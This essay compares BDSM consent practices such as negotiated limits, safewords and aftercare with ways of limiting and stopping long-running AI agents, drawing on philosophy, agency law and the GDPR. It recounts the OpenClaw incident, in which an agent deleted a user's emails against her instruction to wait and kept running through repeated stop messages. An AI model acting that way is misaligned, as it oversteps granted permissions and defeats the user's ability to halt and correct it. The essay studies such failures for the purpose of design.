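# Revocable Consent and Interruption Protocols for Long-Running AI Agents

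## Long-running agents and the consent practices they are compared with

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal a user has set. It may run code, send email, fill in forms or call other online services, and it can work for minutes, hours or days, often with nobody watching. The user needs ways to set limits before the work starts, hear from the agent when a decision comes up, stop the work, and review it afterwards.

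BDSM communities have dealt with the same four needs for decades. BDSM (bondage and discipline, dominance and submission, sadism and masochism) covers consensual practices of restraint, power exchange or pain. These practices carry physical and emotional risk, and one person often gives up much of the ordinary ability to resist or leave, so practitioners rely on explicit procedures: negotiated limits, check-ins, safewords and aftercare. In 2021, researchers in human-computer interaction proposed applying these procedures to technology. Very little work since then has applied them to AI agents, and most claims about how well they fit still rest on analogy.

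### The OpenClaw inbox case

OpenClaw is an open-source program that lets people run a personal agent on their own computer. It became popular in late January 2026, according to ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher’s Emails*, and many people chose to run it on the Mac mini, a small and fairly cheap Apple desktop. The project's website listed clearing the inbox first among the agent's uses.

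Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, spent weeks testing the agent on what she called a toy inbox, where it suggested messages to archive or delete and waited for her answer. This worked, so she gave it the same request for her real inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

The agent began deleting. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a widely read weblog, reposted and described Yue's screenshot of the conversation. The agent's commands appear in the chat as they run. One searches the inbox, up to twenty messages at a time. Another, under the comment "Nuclear option", is meant to trash everything older than 15 February that is not on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 in the evening Yue asked what was going on and what the agent was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, to stop and do nothing at 6:02, and to stop, in capitals, at 6:03. The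 agent kept issuing commands, one of them with a comment about looping until everything old was gone.

Yue found no way to stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini, "like I was defusing a bomb" as she put it, and killed every process on the machine. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, lists the case only as a reported attempt to delete. Afterwards the agent wrote an apology in which it acknowledged breaking her instruction and said it had saved a new hard rule to its memory: show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute.

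According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that it triggered context compaction, in which the software replaces the older part of an agent's working text with a summary, and her instruction was lost in the process. When another user suggested that standing instructions to "be proactive" were to blame, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find before the run but might have missed one, and that she had not figured that part out yet. ForkLog, Windows Central and Fortune all worked from her posts, and none reports that anyone examined the agent's logs. The sequence of events is well documented for an incident of this kind, but the explanation of its cause is a competent user's diagnosis.

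She called it a rookie mistake and blamed overconfidence after the weeks on the toy inbox. In *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Ahmed (2026) reported from the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona that her post had drawn close to ten million views. On the main stage there, Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, asked how anyone could trust such systems enough to delegate to them if a safety specialist at Meta could not.

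Yue did most of what a careful user would do. She first tried the agent on something unimportant, set a limit in plain words, asked what was happening as soon as something looked wrong, and told it to stop three times. Her limit and her stop messages were both text for the model to read, which matters because of how an agent is built.

### How an agent works

At the centre is a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. It cannot delete an email by itself. Around it runs the harness, an ordinary program that turns some of the model's output into actions. The two work in a loop:

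1. The harness assembles the working text: standing instructions, a description of the available tools, the user's request, and a record of everything so far.
2. The model reads all of it and returns either an answer for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to carry out one action with certain inputs.
3. The harness compares the tool call with whatever permission rules it has, then runs it or refuses.
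4. The harness adds the result to the working text and hands the whole of it back to the model.

The loop ends when the model returns an answer without a tool call, when the run reaches a time or cost limit, or when somebody kills the program. In Yue's screenshot, each command is a tool call. A search adds a batch of messages to the working text, the model reads them, and the next call may be another search or a deletion. The loop treats deletions and searches the same way unless somebody has written a rule into the harness to distinguish them.

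The model keeps no memory between passes except the working text. An instruction such as "wait for my approval" can therefore affect the model only while it remains in that text, where the model rereads it at every step. If the harness instead blocks every delete command that the user hasn't confirmed, the block works regardless of what the model has read. The agent promised Yue that it would follow a new hard rule, but that rule was text saved to a file for the model to read later, so it depended on the model reading it.

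An agent's working text has a maximum length, and long jobs, such as reading thousands of emails, reach it. The harness must then drop or shorten some of the text. It usually does this through compaction, in which the model summarizes the older material and continues from the summary. A good summary keeps the user's conditions, but the model may omit them.

The harness also relays the user's messages to the model. It may deliver them between two steps or hold them until the current stretch of work is over. The model receives a typed "stop" as part of a long text, so its effect depends on when it arrives and how the model interprets it.

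On larger jobs, an agent may use a tool to start a subagent, a second run of a model with its own working text. The first agent writes the assignment, the subagent carries it out, and usually only a report comes back. Several subagents may run at once. Delegating work this way keeps each working text short, but the subagent does not receive the user's original request. It has only the limits that the first agent wrote down, and a message that the user types to the first agent does not reach the subagents unless the harness or the first agent passes it along.

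### How common such agents have become

When Yue lost her emails, running a personal agent was still something of a hobby for people willing to set up a spare computer. *How AI Assistants Are Moving the Security Goalposts* includes a passage by the security firm Snyk about enthusiastic early users, such as developers who built websites from their phones while putting babies to sleep and engineers who were away from their desks while their agents fixed failing tests and submitted code.

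Within the year, the largest technology companies were selling the same kind of agent to the general public. Meta launched its agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026 for adults in the United States. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) explains that a chatbot helps to draft an email, while an agent can receive a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it. Users can give Muse a goal, from booking travel to setting up a business, and Meta said that it then "advances the work on its own", opening a browser, filling out forms and negotiating for them. Muse runs on a virtual machine, a walled-off computer in a data centre, so users have no machine of their own, such as a Mac mini, that they can reach to stop it. *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (ABC News, 2026) adds that it can order groceries and call customer service. By 21 October,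 more than ten million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). The figure does not show how many of them let the agent work unattended.

OpenAI released its equivalent, Dots, at the end of September to subscribers paying $100 a month. On 2 December it opened Dots to the $20 tier and to Europe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Dots can browse, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, adds that they can now sign in to websites with the user's stored passwords. The article also reports that Wallet, a purchasing feature that came to the $20 tier in the United States on 2 December, completes a purchase only with the user's approval.

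OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot as an assistant for "ongoing responsibilities" that finds ways to help before the user asks. Only some of its examples include a point of consent. A dot may notice that a television the user bought has become cheaper, look up the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request "once you approve". It may also spot a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and help rearrange the shifts. The description mentions no approval for this, although changing shifts affects other people. These arrangements also have no obvious end. Yue's run went wrong over a few minutes, whereas a dot that watches bills and apartment listings may work for months under permissions its user gave on the first day.

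### What happens in a scene

The basic unit of BDSM practice is the scene, a single encounter with a beginning and an end. The top is the person who acts in it, and the bottom is the person who is acted upon. These terms do not indicate who is in charge, since a bottom may have designed the whole scene and either person can end it.

A scene starts with a conversation. *Aftercare Conversations Might Be the BDSM Practice You Need to Try*, a page from the National Coalition for Sexual Freedom (NCSF), an American advocacy group, gives a typical outline. The partners discuss what they like, what they dislike and their hard limits, which are the things they rule out altogether. Many also name soft limits, which they will accept only with care or under stated conditions. Ayesha Kaak, who studied these negotiations in 2016, found that they cover four topics: the style of play, the parts of the body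 involved, limits, and safewords.

A safeword is an agreed word or gesture that ends or eases a scene. In role-play, partners may agree that one of them will protest, so "no" and "stop" can be part of the script. A real refusal then needs a signal that nobody could mistake for acting. Many people use the traffic-light system, in which green means continue, yellow means ease off or talk, and red means stop. Yellow is useful because a person who has only a stop word may put off using it when they want only a small change.

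Participants keep communicating during the scene, in words and otherwise, and a top who is unsure may pause for a check-in. When the scene ends, they come out of their roles during aftercare, a period of care and talk. Aftercare sometimes continues days later, once both have had time to notice how they feel.

### Three mottoes and what each was meant to fix

BDSM communities have condensed their ethics into mottoes, and the succession of mottoes records an argument about what consent can and cannot guarantee.

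The activist david stein, who wrote his name in lower case, coined "safe, sane and consensual" (SSC) in 1983 for Gay Male S/M Activists, a New York organisation. Outsiders tended to see sadomasochism as abuse, and the phrase distinguished the two. In a later essay, stein said he had meant it as a minimum standard for ethically defensible play. But as the phrase spread to T-shirts and bumper stickers, people began to take "safe" to mean "free of risk". He complained that organisations had come to treat the hard ethical questions as settled, and to define anything that fell short of the motto as abuse and therefore not their concern.

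Gary Switch proposed "risk-aware consensual kink", or RACK, in 1999 on a mailing list of the Eulenspiegel Society, another New York group. He objected to the word "safe" in SSC, arguing that nothing is entirely safe, not even crossing the street. He compared BDSM to mountain climbing, where study, training and technique reduce the danger but don't remove it. Under RACK, an activity is safer or less safe, and consent counts only if the people involved know the risks. Some practitioners keep both mottoes, using SSC to explain themselves to the public and RACK among themselves.

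D. J. Williams and colleagues proposed the 4Cs (caring, communication, consent and caution) in 2014 as a framework for negotiation. They kept the older mottoes' shared concern with consent and risk, and added caring and communication because they thought an agreement about acts and dangers leaves out how participants treat each other during the activity.

The dispute over the word "safe" also applies to agents, though only as an analogy. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) calls the product secure and private, much as SSC calls a scene safe. A description in the spirit of RACK would tell the user which actions the agent cannot undo, which of the user's limits are only written instructions, and what to do if the agent will not stop. Yue knew far more about these risks than most customers will, but a few good weeks with a toy inbox still made her feel safe.

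### What the ethnographies can show

Much of the detailed knowledge of these procedures comes from ethnography, in which a researcher spends long periods among the people under study. The two main books were both published in 2011. For *Playing on the Edge*, Staci Newmahr spent four years as a participant in the public BDSM community of an American city and combined her field notes with members' life stories. For *Techniques of Pleasure*, Margot Weiss attended workshops and parties in the San Francisco Bay Area and interviewed more than sixty practitioners. Weiss, the more sceptical of the two, describes a community devoted to rules, technique and equipment, and argues that its language of free individual choice can hide inequalities of race, gender and class that people bring into a scene.

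Work of this kind is good at showing how people use a rule: when they bend it, what they lose by invoking it, and what they believe it protects. But a designer cannot learn from either book what share of safewords go unheeded, or whether scenes with negotiation cause fewer injuries than scenes without. Both authors also studied organised communities in American cities, where newcomers can take classes and people hear about each other's reputations. People who practise in private, outside such communities, may behave differently.

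### From FRIES to TEASE

Designers borrowed from sexual consent in general before anyone borrowed from BDSM. In the 2017 zine *Building Consentful Tech*, Lee and Toliver argued that people have digital bodies made of their data, and that consent over these, as over physical bodies, involves more than a yes or a no. They built on FRIES, an acronym that the American reproductive health organisation Planned Parenthood uses in sex education. In this model, consent is Freely given, Reversible, Informed, Enthusiastic and Specific.

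The direct precedent for the comparison with agents is *What Can HCI Learn from Sexual Consent?*, a conference paper on human-computer interaction (HCI) by Strengers and colleagues (2021). It starts from a feminist account of consent as an ongoing, voluntary process of negotiation, and applies the five FRIES conditions to three kinds of technology that involve the body: games played with bodily movement, smart devices that try to change a person's habits, and devices with a humanlike persona. It then draws its own guideline, TEASE, from what it calls erotic play practices.

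| Element of TEASE | In a scene | Counterpart in an AI agent, by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | Green to go on, yellow to ease off or talk, red to stop | Separate controls for continuing, revising and halting |
| Establish ongoing dialogue | Check-ins while the scene runs | Progress reports and requests for approval during the run |
| Aftercare | Care and talk afterwards, sometimes days later | Review of what the agent did, and repair |
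| Safewords | A signal that nobody can take for part of the scene | A stop that the harness carries out without the model's help |
| Explicate soft/hard limits | Naming conditions and refusals beforehand | Actions that need approval, and actions that the harness blocks |

FRIES is a set of conditions for judging an agreement. The inbox case fails two of them, since Yue had agreed to suggestions and got deletions (Specific), and her withdrawal at 6:01 changed nothing (Reversible). But a designer who accepts both points still does not know what to build. TEASE is a list of things to do, drawn from BDSM practice because BDSM communities had needed procedures that work in the middle of an activity. *How sexual consent can help us design better technology* (Nickels, 2021) summarises an opinion piece in which two of the paper's authors, Jathan Sadowski and Yolande Strengers, made the case to a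 general audience. They criticised the single yes or no that a company collects when a customer signs up, using smart fridges and voice assistants as examples.

Strengers and colleagues support TEASE with argument and with scenarios of how designers might implement it. They did not test whether adding a safeword to a device reduces harm or makes users feel more in control. The paper also appeared more than a year before ChatGPT, when people used voice assistants to set timers and play music, and did not leave them to work in their email accounts for hours.

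The paper's age also matters because its technologies act on their users by moving their bodies, nudging their habits, or talking to them in a friendly voice. The user is roughly in the position of the bottom in a scene, so it makes sense to give them the safeword. Yue's agent acted on her mail rather than on her, and she gave it orders as a top might, but she was also the one who needed a safeword.

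## Who consents to what when a person hands work to an agent

Philosophers commonly describe consent as a normative power, an ability to change what other people may do by choosing to. The owner's agreement makes taking a bicycle borrowing rather than theft, even though the physical act is the same. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, a short conceptual paper on software agents, repeats the legal philosophers' phrase for this effect, "moral magic". The owner had a claim that everyone else leave the bicycle alone, and waives it by consenting.

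Most of the familiar rules of consent follow from this. Consent has a scope because the owner waives only a particular claim, so a person who lends a bicycle for the afternoon can still complain if the borrower sells it. Consent also requires information. If the borrower hides a plan to race the bicycle down a mountain, the owner has not agreed to that. The claim still belongs to the owner, who can ask for the bicycle back and needs no reason to end the loan, just as they needed none to refuse it. (Promises and contracts differ because they give the other party a claim too, and breaking them may carry a penalty.) People can waive only their own claims, so I can't lend my neighbour's bicycle. This limit matters once an agent has access to an inbox full of other people's letters.

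Scholars disagree about whether consent is a private decision or a communication, and Singh finds a weakness in each view. A decision that stays in someone's head does not explain how another person's permissions change, and it is hard to account for a yes said by mistake by looking only at what people communicate. Singh also discusses Larry Alexander's distinction between wrongdoing, which is harming someone without their real consent, and culpability, which is acting without believing that one has it. If compaction did remove Yue's instruction to wait, a human assistant in the agent's place would have wronged her without being culpable, because nothing in front of them mentioned waiting. Once they had read her 6:01 message, they would no longer have had that excuse.

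### What makes consent valid

Singh groups nine criteria for consent under three standards from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Under the objective standard, the person must communicate consent visibly and act without coercion. Under the subjective standard, they must be mentally fit, intend to consent, pay attention, and have true and complete beliefs about the matter. Under the practical standard, they must meet legal requirements such as a minimum age, and the party receiving consent must not dominate or mislead them.

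Ordinary software falls well short of this. Singh explains that since the 1960s the industry has relied on "notice and choice", in which a company discloses what it will do with people's data and asks them to agree. People accept whatever terms they see, because the terms are complicated and not open to negotiation. A user who connects a mailbox to an agent by clicking through a similar screen has consented visibly, but perhaps in no other sense. The nine criteria also cover only giving consent, not withdrawing it.

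*Yes* (Im, Dimond and colleagues, 2021) uses affirmative consent, the standard under which silence never counts as agreement, to analyse social media. One of its authors, Una Lee, had previously co-written the zine that applied FRIES to technology. The paper condenses the five FRIES conditions into four properties and adds a fifth, "unburdensome".

| Property | Meaning in Im and colleagues | Question for a delegated task, by analogy |
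|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | The person is free of coercion and wants the interaction | Can the user refuse this access and still use the product? |
| Informed | The person has correct information in a form they can take in | Does the user know what the agent is able to delete, spend or disclose? |
| Revertible | The person can revoke consent at any time | Does the work stop, and can the user undo what the agent has done? |
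| Specific | A yes to one action or person is not a yes to others | Does permission to sort mail stretch to deleting it? |
| Unburdensome | Consenting costs so little effort that nobody gives in and says yes | How much work does it take to refuse? |

"Revertible" consent means a person can both end a permission and undo its effects. Im and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to remove every old tag that an ex-partner added but has to delete them one at a time. With agents, ending a permission can be much easier than undoing its effects. A user might need a week to recover the mail an agent deleted, even if stopping the deletion took only a second.

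The last two properties in the table conflict. A user who approves every action gives very specific consent but ends up doing much of the work. Im and colleagues suggest that the consent process should grow with the risk, as when a computer asks the user to confirm deleting 1,299 files. That helps, but consent to delegated work is still hard to make specific, because the user agrees to a series of actions that nobody has chosen yet. This is the main complaint about existing consent mechanisms in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a three-day workshop of thirty experts in Valencia. Those mechanisms assume that a person agrees to an action, the action happens, and the consent is used up. But an agent booking a table may give the user's address to one restaurant, fail to get a reservation, and try another, while the first restaurant still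 has the address.

Im and colleagues illustrate their proposals with mock-ups of fictional platforms, but did not test the mock-ups on users. They say that the framework works best between people and does not explain misinformation well, since that problem is between a person and an object. An agent is hard to place in this framework because it asks and answers in sentences, as a person does, but is a company's product.

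Consent can meet all these conditions and still protect little. In *Bad Sex and Consent*, Woodard discusses people who agree to sex while fearing that a refusal would have made no difference. She calls consent safe only if it could not easily have been irrelevant. Yue's approvals during the weeks on the toy inbox look unsafe by this standard, though this is only an analogy. The agent waited for her answers then but stopped doing so on a longer job.

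### The user as bottom, the agent as top

A bottom who plans a scene may give orders, as Yue did, so it is more useful to assign the roles by who acts during the activity and who has to live with the result. The agent acts. The user gives up control in the meantime and lives with the result, so the user is the bottom.

Quill Kukla, a philosopher at Georgetown University, offers everyday parallels in a 2026 University of Oxford podcast. People pay a trainer to insist on the last twenty push-ups, and a visitor to an unfamiliar city may enjoy letting a friend decide where they walk and eat. Kukla thinks people can hand over control like this, including in a scene, as long as they start from roughly equal power, with neither dependent on the other or afraid of them, and have agreed on a way out.

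Equal power is an odd requirement for a user and an agent. The more worrying inequality is between the user and the company behind the agent, which writes the terms and can change the product. A user can also become dependent on an agent after a fair start. Jenkins and colleagues warn that as people trust an agent more, they tell it more and rely on it more, perhaps too gradually to notice. Someone whose agent has paid the bills for a year is free to dismiss it, but may no longer know which bills are due.

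An agent that works through text also can't watch its user the way a good top watches the bottom. The top may stop before the bottom says anything, but the agent gets the same silence from a user who is content, busy or asleep.

Sleep is a hard case. Bianchi (2022), in *Dangerous Liaisons*, quotes Yale University's rules on sexual misconduct, under which consent must continue throughout an encounter, any participant can revoke it at any time, and nobody who is asleep can give it. Under those rules, an agent would have to stop working whenever its user slept. Few users would want that, and the rule seems too strict here, because touching a sleeping person wrongs them in a way that sorting their receipts does not. But users still cannot exercise their right to withdraw while asleep, so the agent has to rely on the permission they gave in the evening until they wake up. That permission is weakest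 for actions they could not reverse in the morning. Jenkins and colleagues add that the same authorisation may carry different weight from one day to the next, even for an identical task.

Other people's data causes a different problem. Singh imagines an agent that shares photographs for a user. Her consent covers only her own face, so the agent also needs the consent of the friends in the picture. Singh says that, ideally, anyone an action might harm should consent to it. Taken literally, this would stop most office work, since nobody asks a correspondent's permission before letting a secretary open a letter. A more workable rule would distinguish reading a message to sort it from forwarding or publishing it. Scenes have a similar problem. Kukla mentions consensual sex in public in front of people who do not want to see it, where the participants cannot consent for the onlookers. Jenkins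 and colleagues leave open whose consent should govern an agent's effects on bystanders.

When two people share an agent, the rule that any participant can stop a scene carries over rather well, because pausing a shared task usually does less harm than continuing against somebody's will. Letting any one user give permission on behalf of all would be a bad rule. A husband's permission to share the family calendar, for example, does not cover his wife's medical appointments. Shared agents are also open to what security researchers call the confused deputy problem, in which one user can talk an agent with broad access into fetching something that only the other may see. The Valencia workshop concluded that such cases need protocols for group consent and negotiation.

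The mapping is weakest when an agent delegates. A top who handed the bottom over to a stranger halfway through a scene would break the agreement, however skilled the stranger was, but AI agents start subagents all the time. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that human agents appoint subagents too, and asks whether an AI subagent should answer only to the agent that created it or also to the person who started the task.

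There are fairly good ways to limit the scope of delegated authority. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes a scheme in which an agent can pass on part of the authority it received, within narrower limits. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys designs that use cryptography to keep a later delegation from widening the original grant. Withdrawing consent is harder. Jenkins and colleagues note that when a user revokes consent midway, another agent may carry on as though the consent still held. One design in the access-control survey preserves a shared agent's access for as long as any independent line of authorisation remains, so one person's withdrawal does not cancel another's permission. That rule is sensible for an office calendar but would be alarming in a scene.

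### Commanding and consenting

One could object that all this misuses the word "consent", since a user tells an agent what to do rather than consenting to it. Kukla's own account of consent supports the objection. *Kukla on Sexual Negotiation (I)*, a summary by a philosophy seminar, explains that consent is one possible reply to a request. A host can consent when somebody asks to come to a party, but an invited guest doesn't need the host's consent. In the inbox case, Yue made the request, not the agent. A person giving orders also hardly fits the passive role that legal theorists cited by Bianchi assign to the one who consents. John Gardner holds that a person who consents takes the position of patient and puts the other in the position of agent. For Catharine MacKinnon, consent involves an active party who initiates and a passive one who gives way.

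This is right about how most tasks begin but less convincing about the rest of the run. An agent that asks whether it may send a payment is making a request, so the user's yes is consent even in Kukla's narrow sense.

Authorising also shares the two features of consenting that matter most here, which are that it is revocable and limited in scope. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask whether an online platform may shut out its customers' agents. They define the customer's right to use an agent as one with both features: the customer must be able to end the agent's access, and the agent may do only what the customer could do. Because their argument concerns property rights and incentives to invest rather than sexual ethics, the overlap suggests that scope and revocability come with letting someone else use a power that remains one's own, regardless of who proposed the arrangement.

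Other parts of sexual consent may not transfer to delegation. Enthusiasm is the clearest example, since a person can consent to an agent preparing their tax return without feeling enthusiastic about it. Im and colleagues require enthusiasm, but Kukla rejects the requirement even for sex, because it would classify much of sex workers' ordinary work as rape and because some asexual people freely choose sex as a favour to a partner.

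Consent removes a complaint the user would otherwise have had. Authority also lets the agent take on obligations to other people on the user's behalf, which consent alone does not. If an authorised agent orders a sofa, for example, the user may owe the shop the money.

### Taking authority back

Agency law has long addressed what an agent may do for another person, the principal, and when that authority ends. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), the relationship begins when the agent agrees to act under the principal's control. Instructions are rarely complete, so the agent also has implied authority to do what it reasonably understands the task to require. This lets the agent act without specific consent to each step, but it has limits. A human assistant told to clear an inbox might infer permission to delete a few messages, but not after being told to wait.

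In common-law countries, a principal can generally revoke this authority at any time and without a reason, even after promising in a contract not to, though the principal may owe damages for breaking that promise. The exceptions are narrow, such as authority given as security for a debt. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential American statement of the rules, revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it. The moment of notice is usually easy to identify with a human agent, but it is harder with software because the user's message may reach the harness well before the model reads it, and the agent can do a lot in between.

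Revocation also has to reach third parties who deal with the agent, whereas a safeword such as "red" only has to reach the people in the room. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) contrasts actual authority, which depends on the principal's consent, with ostensible authority, which arises when the principal's words or conduct lead a third party to reasonably rely on the agent. A shop that has filled an agent's orders for months may be able to hold the user to the next one if nobody has told it that the arrangement is over. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) stresses that agency law always concerns three parties: the principal, the agent and whoever deals with the agent.

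Article 7(3) of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right to withdraw consent at any time and requires that it "be as easy to withdraw as to give consent". Seymour, Coté and Such (2023), in *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice*, match each of the five properties from Im and colleagues with a passage of the regulation, and quote this one for "revertible". They study Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, which let people share personal data with other companies' services by saying "I approve". Earlier research had found that withdrawing consent required a different method. Yue's agent did far worse by this measure, because she gave it permission by typing a sentence but could not withdraw permission the same way.

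Article 7(3) of the GDPR applies only to personal data, and only where consent is the legal ground for using them. The GDPR has five other grounds, including the performance of a contract, which a company running an agent may well rely on. Withdrawing consent also does not make earlier processing unlawful. Article 7(3) was written for a related problem, but it is a good benchmark for most of what agents do.

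### The agent's own consent

A scene needs the top's consent too, and agency law requires a human agent to agree to the role. Singh similarly argues that a software agent that joins a system must consent to its role, because it becomes subject to the system's norms. This consent can be a formal acceptance of rules and need not involve feelings. Whether work could wrong an AI model is a separate question, which depends on whether the model has interests that count morally. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it is highly uncertain about this. In October 2026 it nevertheless banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, for extreme cases only, as Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. In TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings*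 (December 2026), he calls protecting their welfare "very dangerous" because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. This dispute is about how people may treat a model, and Anthropic's ban does not require anyone to ask for a model's agreement before giving it a job or stopping it.

### Invitations and exits

Kukla mainly objects to how much attention consent gets. In a 2018 article in the journal *Ethics*, Kukla argued that a choice between consenting and refusing leaves out most of what people need to say to each other. As Bianchi reports the argument, they also have to settle which activities they want, what their limits are and when to stop. Good encounters more often start with an invitation than a request. People who make an invitation show that they hope for a yes, but they have no right to feel aggrieved by a no. Kukla gives equal weight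 to talk that sets up a safe framework and a way out. Consent is not valid in the first place unless everyone involved can clearly communicate that they want to withdraw.

Bianchi argues that describing a sexual advance as an invitation or an offer hides the inequality between the parties and leaves it in place. Her worry applies, by analogy, to agents that look for work on their own. OpenAI's example of a dot that notices a price drop and proposes a refund request is close to an offer, and most people would welcome it. But a proposal to buy something could seem just as helpful while serving a shop's interests. Jenkins and colleagues list advertisers, platform operators and tool providers among those who may shape an agent's behaviour through default settings or commercial incentives.

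Kukla also requires less of the person consenting than Singh does. Singh requires true and complete beliefs, which would disqualify nearly everyone who hands work to an agent, since even its developers cannot list what it will do. In the University of Oxford podcast, Kukla describes autonomy as a matter of degree and says that requiring full autonomy would rule out almost all sex, and medical treatment too. At minimum, people must be able to express what they want, understand what the other wants, decide against something, and respect the other's wish to stop. Both parties need that last ability. Yue met all of these requirements, but her agent kept deleting when she wanted it to stop.

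Whether the minimum is enough depends on what Kukla calls scaffolding, the support that surrounds a decision. Some of it is communication, such as agreeing beforehand how each person will signal that they want to stop. Some is physical, such as being able to leave and having somewhere to go. The rest is laws, cultural norms and friends to ask about what is normal. Two people with the same mental capacities can therefore differ in their ability to consent.

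Yue's communication was good, but the physical support was poor, since she could stop the agent only if she was close enough to reach her computer. Users of a hosted agent like Muse can stop it only by whatever means the company has built.

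## Setting limits before the work starts and keeping them in force

Most of the scaffolding that Kukla describes has to exist before anything begins. Partners in a scene build it by negotiating, and a user who delegates a task does something similar, usually much faster, by writing a prompt, ticking boxes on a permission screen or choosing which folder the agent may open.

### A negotiation, step by step

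Communities differ in the details, but most practitioners would recognise this sequence:

1. The partners say what they want from the scene, including anything they insist on. Some call this a requirement limit: a person may agree to a scene only if it ends with plenty of aftercare.
2. They name their hard limits. The top can set these as well as the bottom. In casual play, people widely regard a partner who claims to have no limits as unsafe.
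3. They go through their soft limits and attach a condition to each, such as going slowly or asking first.
4. They disclose health problems and risks. A person with a back injury may rule out any blow to the back. NCSF's *Crafting Consent in Kinky and Multiple-Partner Relationships* also expects partners to discuss how they have reduced the risks through study, training and practice, so the top has something to disclose too.
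5. They agree on a safeword or a silent signal, and sometimes on a time when the scene will end.

Many people prepare with a yes-no-maybe list. Ajeno's *After Consent* describes it as a spreadsheet with dozens of rows, one per activity. A "no" is a hard limit, and a "maybe" is usually a soft limit that needs more discussion. People often combine the list with opt-in negotiation, in which partners choose only from the list and do nothing they haven't discussed. In opt-out negotiation, they agree on a general kind of scene and name the exceptions.

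Opt-in negotiation leads to a common rule that anyone may remove an activity during the scene, but nobody may add one. The usual reason is that a person deep in a scene may agree to things they would have refused an hour earlier. NCSF's best practices similarly call for spoken or written consent to specific activities in advance, and do not accept gestures, body language or past behaviour as a substitute.

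An agent that asks for wider access halfway through a job asks at a bad time. The user has already spent time on the task, wants it finished, and may be reading the request on a phone in a queue.

### What a list leaves out

Ajeno has negotiated scenes with and without such lists and prefers to do without. One objection is that two people who agree on what a slap is may still mean different things by "objectification". Another is that a list specifying every action, with its intensity and duration, would never end. Ajeno grants that experienced practitioners develop a feel for what needs saying, and that neither problem makes lists useless.

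The more serious objection to a list is that people may not know what they want beforehand. Before a rope scene with a new partner, after a long break during the pandemic, Ajeno answered "I don't know" to many of the standard questions. They talked for well over an hour and settled little, but they got a good sense of which matters needed care, and Ajeno trusted the partner to respond well if one came up. Ajeno also warns that if prior agreement is the only test, people can dismiss any harm that occurs within the agreement.

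Interview research supports the view that negotiation is a skill as well as a form to fill in. For *Consent Lessons from a Queer Kink Community*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Doppelbauer (2025) interviewed newcomers and people with more than ten years in the scene. Doppelbauer describes consent there as ongoing and relational, and says members develop skills in knowing and expressing their own limits. The thesis builds on a 2021 study by Robin Bauer, who complained that BDSM research mostly treats consent as "an uncomplicated given". Bauer examined how lesbian, bisexual, trans and queer practitioners' consent techniques disrupt ordinary sexual norms, and the limits of those techniques. Doppelbauer is an insider who sought out people for whom consent works, so the thesis is a better guide to good practice than to how often negotiation fails.

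Users of agents face both of Ajeno's main problems. The instruction "Clean up my inbox" is at least as vague as "objectification", and many users discover one of their own limits only when the agent proposes to cross it.

### Four places to put a limit

| Way of setting a limit | How it works | If the model forgets or misreads the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | The user types the limit, and the model reads it along with everything else | Nothing else stops the action |
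| Plan approval | The agent looks around, writes a plan and waits for the user to edit or accept it | Nothing else stops the action, unless the harness compares each tool call with the plan |
| Allow, ask and block rules | The harness checks each tool call against stored rules | The rule still applies |
| Sandbox | The agent works in a closed-off environment with only some files and services | Everything outside stays out of reach |

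Products combine several kinds of limits. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Users can store rules that always allow certain actions, and they can switch on a sandbox. The sandbox is safe, but users have to configure each new capability, and tasks that need the network break its isolation.

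Agents have an advantage over scenes here. A scene has no harness, so every limit depends on the top remembering and respecting it.

### What permission systems let users say

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), the most systematic account of these tools, reviews 21 systems that let individual users set an agent's limits. Most are research proposals from 2024 to 2026. Many products instead apply one policy to everybody. For example, a rule that passport details may go only to recognised airlines is too strict for a customer who books through a small travel agency and too loose for one who never wants to share those details.

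For each system, the researchers recorded how users state a limit, how the software turns it into an internal rule, and how it enforces that rule. The systems shared three recurring aims, which were little work for the user, rules with a precise formal meaning, and enforcement by ordinary code that gives the same answer every time. Roughly half of the systems pursued each aim, and none fully achieved all three. The aims conflict because a limit in plain English takes little effort to write but often needs an AI model to interpret it.

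Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it, and two of those allow changes only between sessions. The other fifteen may give users no clear way to take back a permission, which is a strange omission in systems meant to give users control.

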